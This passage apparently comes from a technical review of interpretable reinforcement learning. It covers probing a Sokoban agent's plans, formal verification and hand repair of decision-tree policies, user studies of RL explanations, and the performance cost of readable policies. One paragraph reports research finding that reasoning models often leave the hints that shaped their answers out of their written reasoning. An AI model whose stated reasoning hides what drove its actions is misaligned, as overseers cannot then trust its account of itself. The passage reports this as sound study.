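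Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this game would consist of facts about single squares. They trained probes to predict two things for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each probe answers a question about one square of the board, using only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later in the episode. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what is needed to predict the agent's moves.

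The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

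They then edited the plan. A trained probe holds a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible answer, and adding w to the numbers stored for a square, g, pushes the network towards that answer:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for the path of a box, each with a short route and a long one. The unedited agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

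| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits serve as a control, since any disturbance might drive the agent off its usual path. They sent it the long way in roughly 30% of the path levels, though the rate varied widely between sets of random weights. Edits using the probe weights worked far more often, and the agent still finished the puzzle, which a merely damaged network would be unlikely to do. The evidence is weakest for box paths in the first layer, where the success rates of the random and probe edits are closest.

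This is good evidence that the agent acts on these predictions, although it comes from only 25 hand-made designs of each type, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected to get 200 levels. The edits can't show that the probes found everything the network uses to plan. The method also requires guessing well which concepts to look for, which is much easier on a grid of 64 squares than in traffic. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other agents and in a small Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

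### Agents that write out their reasons

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out something that determined the action. The policy is the network that produces both the reasoning and the action, so reading the reasoning doesn't replace probing the network. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may not be easier to check in this way.

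## Proving properties of a readable policy and repairing it by hand

A decision tree that chooses an agent's actions shows every factor behind each choice, because its tests are the entire calculation, whereas a language-model agent's written reasons can omit the deciding factor. The tree's tests are also simple enough for a computer to check them for every possible state, not just the states that come up in a few thousand episodes.

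### Searching the leaves for a bad state

Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of states. In the three-node tree for Mountain Car, the "push left" leaf covers positions from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocities from −0.07 up to 0. Suppose an engineer wants to be sure the tree never pushes left between position 0.4 and the flag at 0.5. A program adds those two limits to the leaf's own limits and looks for a state that satisfies all of them. It finds, for example, position 0.45 and velocity −0.002, which is a counterexample to the engineer's rule. If no such state existed, that would prove the rule for every state.

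The policy's action in the counterexample is a real mistake, since at 0.45 a right push is stronger than gravity and would carry the car to the flag. But a car that starts near the valley floor never gets into that state. Beyond about 0.39 a right push is always stronger than gravity, so a car that climbs past that point keeps climbing. To exclude unreachable states like this one, a proof has to follow the policy through the environment's equations, starting from the states where episodes begin.

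Many neural networks also divide the states into regions with a simple formula in each, but they can have far more regions than a tree. The Atari Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues has 385 leaves. A network with 128 hidden units that switch on and off, the size of the arm-swinging one, has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active units, though most never occur.

### How hard the questions are in theory

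Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. They worked out how the time needed to answer a question about a single decision grows with the size of the model:

| Question | Tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to alter the outcome? | quick | quick | hard (NP-complete) |
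| Do these particular inputs guarantee the outcome? | quick | quick | hard (coNP-complete) |
| How few inputs are enough to guarantee it? | hard (NP-complete) | quick | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | quick | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

"Quick" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard questions, every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

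A program can find the smallest change that alters a tree's decision in one pass through the nodes, working up from the leaves. A leaf with the other outcome scores 0, and a leaf with the same outcome scores infinity. Each test takes the lower of two scores, that of the branch the current input follows and that of the other branch plus 1 for changing the input.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same advantage over networks for questions about how much could change without altering the outcome.

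These results support the common belief that trees are easier to analyse than networks, but they describe worst cases, so particular networks may still be easy to check. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The measure covers only single decisions, while a policy makes many in a row.

### VIPER's three checks

Bastani and colleagues checked the trees that VIPER had copied from networks for robustness, correctness and stability.

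A policy is robust at a state s₀ if small errors in the inputs don't change its action. In symbols, π(s) = π(s₀) for every state s whose features all lie within ε of those of s₀. For a tree, the largest safe ε is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. Suppose the ball is at height 100 and the paddle at 106, and a leaf with a different action requires a ball above 110 and a paddle below 104. The gaps are 10 and 2. Both features may shift at once, so the distance to this leaf is the larger gap, 10. A program computes this distance for every leaf with a different action and keeps the smallest.

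For the 769-node Atari Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states, and ε was between 0.5 and 2.8. Reluplex, a leading network verifier of the time, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It was also less precise, locating the limit only to within 0.1. The comparison used a separately trained network with the same seven inputs as the tree, because VIPER's teacher worked from images. Larger trees also take longer to verify. The 7,967-node tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state, longer than Reluplex took for its fastest state.

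Robustness is a fairly weak property, since a robust policy can still choose bad actions. Bastani and colleagues chose it for Atari Pong mainly because it doesn't require equations for the game, which they didn't have.

To prove correctness, they therefore built a toy version of Pong. The ball bounces without losing speed in a field 30 units wide and 20 high, with the paddle at the bottom and a wall in place of the opponent. To show that the tree never loses, it is enough to prove that any ball starting in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to go down and back. The same argument then applies to every later trip. A property that carries over from each trip to the next in this way is called an inductive invariant.

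Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's motion and the 31-node tree's tests at each step as linear inequalities. They then used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for a starting state from which the ball would not return. With 16 leaves and 40 steps, there are about 10⁴⁸ conceivable sequences of leaves, but Z3 can discard large groups of them at once.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the swinging paddle misses a ball near the edge of the screen. The tree's perfect score had not revealed this fault. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, so they added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the counterexample, but this only made the tree's odd behaviour harmless and did not correct it. After each repair, they ran the solver again and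 proved that the tree never loses. Every check took less than 5 seconds.

They used the same approach to prove, in 1.5 seconds, that a cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for the first 10 steps of a 200-step episode. The proof replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright.

Stability requires the pole to settle upright, not just to avoid falling over. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. If such a function exists for a region of states, the system must settle at the goal from anywhere in that region.

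Neither the first cart-pole tree nor its teacher was stable, despite perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues then copied a different teacher, a conventional controller with stability guarantees near the upright position, into a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. In 3.9 seconds, they proved the new tree stable from any state in which the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are all within 0.03 of zero. This proof also approximates the motion, but more closely, with a polynomial of degree 5. It covers only the leaf that contains the upright position, so it is a proof about a single linear controller, which the tree makes easy to isolate. A search through small cells, which would also work for a network, covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the same volume in more than 10 minutes.

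### Longer proofs for trees

Ten steps are a small part of an episode, so *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs by following whole sets of states. It starts with a box that contains every starting state and splits it along the tree's tests, so that the policy takes a single action in each piece. It then moves each piece forward by one step, wraps the result in a new box, and repeats. Because the boxes contain every state the policy can reach, and possibly some it never reaches, a "safe" result is a proof but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

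They tested trees trained with SYMPOL. In cart-pole, the program verified an average of 63.8 steps out of 200. It could not verify the full 200 steps for any of the trees with a near-maximal return, and for one of them it verified only 27. Some of these trees may be safe, but their high returns don't prove it.

VESPA also uses the counterexamples for repair. In cart-pole, it traces each unsafe box back ten steps, to a point where the agent might still recover, and starts half of the new training episodes there. The average number of verified steps rose to at least 92.7. Two rounds of this training brought as much improvement as ten rounds without counterexamples. In the version of Mountain Car with adjustable force, 53 of 60 runs turned a failing tree into one that provably reaches the flag within 200 steps from every starting position.

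### Network verifiers since 2018

Current network verifiers are much stronger than Reluplex. The most successful ones take a box of inputs and calculate lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer. If even the worst output within these limits is acceptable, the property holds for the whole box. If not, the verifier splits the problem, for example by treating a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, and tries again. Graphics processors can run many of these cases at once.

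An annual competition compares such programs. It had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, handles image networks, networks with memory, and transformers, the architecture behind language models. A Pong network with seven inputs is tiny by comparison, so the 2018 timings probably overstate the advantage trees have today when checking single decisions.

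A proof about a whole episode must apply the same policy network several times, at successive steps. Until 2026, the competition's standard format for properties could not express this. A new version addresses the limitation. Ladner and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees for network policies a major barrier to using them.

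Barceló and colleagues proved that trees have a theoretical advantage, and a program can split a box of states exactly along a tree's tests. The cart-pole results show that long proofs are still not easy, because the environment's equations add difficulties. A tree's more lasting advantage may be that an engineer can read the faulty branch once a verifier has found a counterexample.

### What a proof leaves out

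A proof of correctness covers only the equations in the model. Toy Pong has no friction, for example, and a real paddle motor might respond late. The proof also assumes that the named inputs are correct, so it doesn't account for a detector's mistakes. A robustness check partly addresses those mistakes. If ε is 2 at some state, the action there stays the same even when every reading is off by nearly 2.

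Someone also has to think of the property to be proved. The cart-pole policy had perfect scores, and its instability showed up only when Bastani and colleagues tested for it. The Pong agent that steered by the wrong paddle could be proved never to lose if the equations assumed that the opponent always follows the ball. In their later comparison of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues measured verification times on 500 random questions per environment, and they call designing questions that cover all risks an open problem.

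A proof about a decision tree copied from a neural network does not apply to the network. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the toy Pong network had faults of its own.

### Editing a policy like any other program

Adding a test to the toy Pong tree was a repair by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that makes such repairs easier. INTERPRETER copies a network into a small tree that can test single features or the difference between two. It then prints the tree as ordinary Python code, with an "if" for each test.

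In the submarine game Seaquest, the manual tells players to rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies. Both the network and the 32-node program copied from it neglected to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

Without retraining, the agent saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. The new line takes priority over the rest of the program, including any rule for dodging enemies, so anyone making such an edit should also check how long the submarine survives.

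They repaired the wrong-paddle fault in Pong in the same way. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, which they replaced with the ball's height. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving. The edit took less work than the earlier repair, which required training a new agent. However, the evidence for the edited programs comes from play, and nobody proved that they are correct.

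### Correcting a network with its own rules

Readable rules can also repair a policy that stays a network. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, do this with a method called LEGIBLE:

1. Record 600 episodes and learn short rules that describe when the network takes or avoids an action.
2. Extend each rule to related situations, using symmetries that a person has written down.
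3. Run the network with the extended rules in force, and keep those that raise the return.

In a Pac-Man game, one learned rule was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". Rotating it gives the same rule for the other three directions. The agent had not fully learned this seemingly obvious rule for each direction, and enforcing a similar rule in all four improved the agent.

While the agent runs, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that the rules forbid. If the rules that apply call for exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the network chooses among the actions that remain. The table shows average returns in five driving tasks:

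| Task | Network | Trained twice as long | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

Tappler and colleagues report that the largest improvement was 273%, on the fast highway task. The averages in the table imply about 303%, perhaps because the two figures combine results from the five trained networks differently. By either figure, the rules helped far more than doubling the training did. The gain on the intersection task is small enough that it could be due to chance.

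It is less clear that the symmetries caused the improvement on the highway. Tappler and colleagues compared them with random rules of similar length. In the fast version, 20% of the random rule sets raised the return significantly, compared with 12% of those built from symmetries. The original networks may have been so weak there that many kinds of interference helped. In Pac-Man, the symmetries were clearly better, with success rates of 8% to 16%, compared with at most 4% for random rules.

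The symmetries are also assumptions that a person has to check. One converts rules for changing to the left lane into rules for changing to the right lane, which would be wrong in a country where drivers may overtake only on the left.

LEGIBLE works with networks that output Q-values, and Tappler and colleagues report that enforcing rules does not work well for PPO agents. Reading the rules still helped them diagnose why their PPO agents often ran into dangerous ghosts in Pac-Man. Ghosts are safe to touch only for a short time after the player eats a capsule. In the smallest level, 60% of the rules from the Q-value networks depended on whether a ghost was safe, compared with 21% of those from the PPO networks.

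## Whether explanations help people predict and repair agents

Tappler and colleagues could diagnose their Pac-Man agents from LEGIBLE's rules, but they had designed the method and knew the game. Researchers have to test an explanation on other people to find out whether it helps them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study.

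### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest test is to ask people how well they understood an explanation, how satisfied they were, or how much they trust the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record opinions, and that researchers often treat them as proof that an explanation works. They want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do. That takes a question with a right answer or a task with a score. The table draws on their list and adds the search for faults:

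| Test | What a good result shows | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate understanding, satisfaction or trust | People like the explanation | They may still be wrong about the agent |
| Predict the next action | People can work out single decisions | Sometimes easy to guess, and of little use for long-run behaviour |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | People see what the behaviour is for | Needs a separately trained agent for each goal |
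| Name a change that would alter the action | People know what the action depends on | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Find or fix a fault | The explanation helps with debugging | Covers only the faults that researchers planted |
| Finish a task with the agent | The explanation helps in use | A team can score well without any explanation |

Some of these tests are almost mechanical when the policy is small and readable. A reader of the three-line Mountain Car policy can calculate the next push and how much the car's speed would have to change to reverse that push. Asking people to predict such a policy's actions therefore mainly tests its simulatability. When researchers use a prediction test on a post hoc explanation, they have to leave the next action out of the explanation because it would give away the answer.

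Prediction accuracy also depends on how many actions an agent can choose from. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares predictions in a game with four possible actions and in one with 144. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time in the first game and 0.7% in the second. People also do better than random guessing when an agent does the obvious thing, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation.

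Researchers can measure trust by having people choose between agents instead of rating their trust. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people pairs of Pac-Man agents and asked which one they would want playing for them to achieve a certain goal. By this measure, trust in an agent is appropriate only if the agent suits the goal.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

The game with four actions comes from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack one of four quadrants each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. The participants were 124 university students who had never taken a course in AI.

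Each student predicted the agent's target for 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, with saliency maps, bars showing the Q-value of each part of the reward, both, or neither. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but students who saw only one did not. The bars helped some students notice a flaw in the agent's estimates. It predicted heavy losses from hitting friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, because its estimates reflected its behaviour during training, which included random attacks. Only eight students mentioned this, and all eight had seen the bars, which is unlikely to be chance since only about half the students saw them. The evidence that saliency maps have a benefit of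 their own is weaker. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the maps, which could easily be luck.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the students with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some students with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while students without explanations could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health". Students with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

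More information did help at one decision. Everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the bars did not make clear. Some students who had also seen the saliency maps worked it out.

No group's predictions improved over the session. The test was hard because students predicted each decision before seeing its explanation and had to generalise from earlier ones. An engineer who has the explanation for the decision in question has more information.

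### Confident answers about Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people, recruited online, situations from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals it had. Everyone answered four questions for each of four methods:

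| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards predicted for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence that names the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% correct answers. The study had no group without explanations, but the sentence naming the next action comes close, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest it as a possible baseline. People felt they understood that sentence almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was near that of guessing. The reward forecast led to more correct answers than the sentence or the saliency map, yet it got the lowest rating.

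People's confidence only sometimes indicated whether they were right. When they were very confident, they were right 60.3% of the time after watching the video but 20.8% of the time after reading the next action.

The reward forecast raised accuracy well above guessing for only one of the four goals, so its average overstates how well it worked for the other three. People identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and they could recognise it from a minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those that influence the network.

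Participants did better than guessing on every goal only with the video, which shows more of the agent's behaviour but contains no information about how the network chooses its actions. Even so, only 11 of the 100 people identified all four goals with it. Some participants wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them, so clearer instructions might raise all the scores.

How well people feel they understand an agent can differ from how well they do on tests, probably partly because nothing corrects a wrong impression. Someone who can think of a plausible reason why a saliency map highlights a ghost feels that the map made sense, whatever goal the agent had. Feedback doesn't always fix this. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) asked 20 participants questions about a robot team's plans. Participants used either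 a separate flow chart for each robot or a table of who does what with a list of rules about the order. They got an average of 4.25 of 6 questions right with the table and rules and 3.1 with the flow charts. The researchers told them their scores before asking for ratings, but only one of seven ratings was significantly higher for the table and rules. With so few people, the study could have missed moderate differences in the ratings.

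In the second study, 21 people used written answers to questions such as why certain robots don't do a task. Participants predicted correctly more often with the new explanations than with the older kind, and they rated the new ones better on all seven scales. Ratings can therefore agree with performance, but researchers have to measure both to know whether they do.

### Finding the cause of a failure

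People have done much better at identifying what had gone wrong. Olson and colleagues (2021) studied a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship because they had masked the pixels showing its position. They showed non-experts counterfactual states, which are altered screens on which the agent would have chosen a different action. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. This flaw was fairly easy to spot, since even the lower figure is more than half.

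Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used pictures in a similar way. Their agents learned to make coffee in a simple grid world, following unusual recipes that could include lava. The researchers then changed something in the world, and the agents failed or took detours. All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of the state in which the agent would have taken the right action. To identify the cause, participants picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

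| Change to the world | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe did not need was gone | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A needed object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A needed object was gone | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large effect, and people with the images took no longer to answer. But the researchers deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so the generated image would largely show that world before the change. Finding the cause is then close to comparing two pictures. The images might help less if an agent were trained in varied surroundings, because there would be no single typical scene to generate.

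The group with images also reported more satisfaction, less mental effort and more trust. Higher trust is a questionable sign of success, because participants had just watched the agent do badly four times. If the explanations had calibrated people's trust, those who understood the failures best might have trusted the agent less in a changed kitchen.

### Explanations in words, and the errors in them

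In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to train a decision tree to imitate an agent. They then had a language model turn the tree's path for the current state into a short explanation. They studied these explanations in a simulated rescue mission where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the path checks only for unexplored rooms and not for visible rubble, the explanation can be that the engineer is exploring for now.

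The participants were 29 university students. They watched part of a mission, predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The study compares the chances of a correct prediction through odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

| The text based on the tree path, compared with | Odds ratio for a correct prediction |
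|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 |
| A language model's text based on samples of the agent's behaviour | 14.2 |
| The tree path itself, put into words with a fixed template | 18.1 |

With an odds ratio of 4.0, someone who is right half the time without an explanation would be right 80% of the time with one. The study also found no significant difference between how well the texts and explanations by a human expert worked.

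The comparison with the tree path matters most for readable policies. If the ratios are comparable, the odds of a correct prediction were about four and a half times lower with the raw path than with no explanation (18.1 / 4.0). Zhang and colleagues did not test that comparison directly, and their estimates have wide margins. A likely reason for the path's poor result is that it gives the conditions for the current action, while the students had to predict the next one. A statement of the agent's purpose is more useful for predicting the next step than a list of conditions. The students could have looked up the next action in the whole tree, but the study didn't give it to them.

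People's preferences were again a poor guide to what helped them. They showed no clear preference between text explanations based on tree paths and those based on samples of behaviour, although the latter led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but that they still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

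Language models also hallucinate, meaning they state false things as fact. Zhang and colleagues asked the students to mark errors in the explanations, and found no significant link between the actual errors and the ones students marked. Actual errors also didn't significantly change how well students predicted. Errors that students thought they saw were linked to worse predictions only when the comparison was with the human expert's explanations.

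These results don't show that false explanations are harmless. The odds ratio for noticing a real error was 1.6, but its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with students spotting errors fairly well or not at all. Even an error that is irrelevant to the next move, such as a wrong remark about a distant room, may mislead someone deciding whether to rely on the agent later.

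### A repair test that uses a language model

Rachum and colleagues point out that earlier studies comparing several methods asked people to predict or identify things, never to fix the agent. In August 2026 they proposed a benchmark, EvalXRL, to fill this gap. They first break an agent on purpose. For example, in a grid world with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point, they train it with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one then counts for only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 points, so the agent tends to take the small one.

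A language model that writes code, such as Claude Opus 4.8, then gets the agent's source code, its parameters and one explanation method. It can apply the method repeatedly, form a guess about the fault, test the guess, and retrain the agent. A separate program that the model cannot alter calculates

repair score = (performance after repair − broken performance) / (healthy performance − broken performance)

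and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The same model also attempts the repair with no explanation method, and once more with a plain description of the fault. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points and a healthy one earns 100. If the model gets it to 80 with reward decomposition and to 60 without any method, the scores are 0.75 and 0.5, and reward decomposition gets credit only for the difference of 0.25.

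Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause. An earlier study also gives reason for low expectations. Mills and colleagues (2023) had a language model predict another model's behaviour and found that no explanation method improved its predictions.

The design has some weaknesses, most of which the proposal discusses. A model that can read the training code may find a discount factor of 0.3 without the help of an explanation, which would leave the methods little to add. The faults are also invented, and real bugs may be messier. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails with a language model is unlikely to help a person, and they plan to check this with about 12 people. The argument seems doubtful for videos and saliency maps, since people may well read pictures better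 than the model does, and a video was the best explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

The proposal contains no results, and none seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

### What people have done with readable policies

Most of these experiments gave lay people an explanation of an agent in a small game without showing them its policy, so they provide little evidence about policies that people can read. However, alongside their work on soft trees, Silva and colleagues compared how well people could interpret a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. People interpreted the tree and the rules significantly better than the network. This supports the claim that small trees are simulatable. Qian and colleagues measured roughly the same property when people followed a printed tree.

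A decision tree that people can follow does not necessarily help them in practice. Paleja and colleagues (2021) had people work in a team with an agent and showed some of them its decision tree. The explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse, apparently because paying attention to them hurt the experts' performance more than the information helped. Rachum and colleagues call this the closest study to their own idea of scoring a finished task, but they note that its agent had a hand-designed policy rather than a learned one.

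The evidence on repair consists of demonstrations by the people who built the methods. Kohler and colleagues fixed the Pong and Seaquest programs by editing one or two lines, but the Pong fault was already known, and no outsider had to find it. In a fair test, researchers would plant a fault, give one group the tree that controls the agent and another group a network with a post hoc explanation, and count how many people in each group find and fix the fault. None of the studies above does this. EvalXRL's list of methods includes trees and programs extracted from a network, but Rachum and colleagues plan to start with reward decomposition, counterfactuals and written explanations of actions. Even if a later round included the trees, they would only describe the broken network, not control the agent.

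## What readability costs in performance

Anyone choosing between a network and a readable policy also needs to know how much return the readable one gives up. The usual measurement subtracts one policy's return from the other's, but this gap has two parts:

network's return − readable policy's return
= (network's return − best return possible in the readable form)
+ (best return possible in the readable form − readable policy's return)

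The first bracket is the return lost by restricting the policy's form, for example to eight leaves. No training method can avoid this loss. The second bracket is the return lost to imperfect search, which a better training method could still recover.

A readable policy can lose far more performance because of how it was found than because of its form. In the pothole game of Topin and colleagues, the network scores close to 50, the best one-leaf tree 45, and a one-leaf copy of the network about −33. The network and the copy are about 83 points apart. About 5 of those points are due to the one-leaf form, and the other 78 are due to the search missing the best one-leaf tree. Someone who saw only the scores of the network and the copy would wrongly conclude that a one-leaf tree can't drive on this road.

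If a tree scores 45, we know that restricting the policy to a tree loses at most 5 points, but a score of −33 leaves open how well other trees could do. To show that no good tree exists, someone has to rule out every tree of that size, as OMDT can on small problems. Most published gaps are therefore upper limits on the performance lost by restricting the policy to a readable form. This matters for Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models wherever a readable one does equally well, because a company can honestly fail to find a readable model that exists.

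A readable policy can perform worse because its form can't express the best strategy, or because training fails to find a good policy in that form. *DiPRL* builds programs from if-else statements alone, and the paper warns that training may settle on a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs a loop. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies to imitate experts and did not get competitive results on two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, within a reasonable training time. The search is a more likely cause than the linear form, because other researchers had already found strong linear policies for earlier versions of both robots.

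### Mazes, where the form costs nothing

For one family of tasks, restricting the policy to a decision tree provably loses no performance. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, studied mazes with d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles. At each step, the agent changes one coordinate by 1 and loses one point, until it reaches the goal. They proved that every such maze has an optimal policy that is an oblique decision tree whose depth grows no faster than log k + 2^d.

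In two dimensions, the construction goes as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines cut the maze into rectangular cells, each either completely free or completely blocked. The points where lines cross are called corners.
2. Inside a free cell, the order of steps doesn't matter. Three steps right and two up cost five points in any order. It follows that some shortest path always goes from the start to a corner of its cell and then from corner to corner.
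3. The number of corners is finite, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can calculate V(c), the number of steps from each corner c to the goal.
4. The tree finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the list of lines. It then compares (distance to c) + V(c) for the cell's corners and heads for the corner with the lowest total.

With ten obstacles, a flat maze has up to 21 vertical and 21 horizontal lines. Finding the cell takes about five tests in each direction, and choosing among four corners takes three more, so a person could work out a move in about 13 tests. But the lines create up to 484 cells, most with four corners to choose from, so the tree could have well over a thousand leaves. The theorem limits the tree's depth but not its total size. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call their trees interpretable without checking that they are.

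The term 2^d also grows quickly, reaching 131,072 for a state with 17 features, like that of the half-cheetah robot. The proof covers randomness only where a move fails with a fixed probability and the agent stays where it is. Such failures multiply the cost of every path by the same factor, so they don't change which path is best. The proof doesn't cover slippery ice, where the agent can slide in a direction it didn't choose.

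Mansour and colleagues also show two policies for the same maze that reach the goal in equally few steps but need decision trees of different depths. A student tree trained to copy a network may therefore end up deeper than necessary without reaching the goal any faster.

### Robots that run on weighted sums

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies for the robots of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. The half-cheetah has 17 readings and six motors, so its policy needs 102 weights.

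The training method is almost as simple as the policies. It adds a small random change δ to the weights M and runs the robot, then subtracts the same change and runs it again. After trying several such changes, it updates the weights by

M ← M + step size × average of [return(M + νδ) − return(M − νδ)] · δ

where ν sets the size of the changes. If adding δ worked better than subtracting it, the weights move towards δ. Mania and colleagues also divide each update by the spread of the returns, put all sensor readings on a common scale and, on some tasks, ignore the least promising changes.

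Mania and colleagues compared the results with published figures for soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method for training networks at the time. The first two columns of numbers show the methods' results after equal amounts of simulation. The SAC figures are approximate because the researchers read them off graphs. The last column gives the result of the best linear policy from all their runs.

| Robot | Linear policy | SAC network | Best linear policy found |
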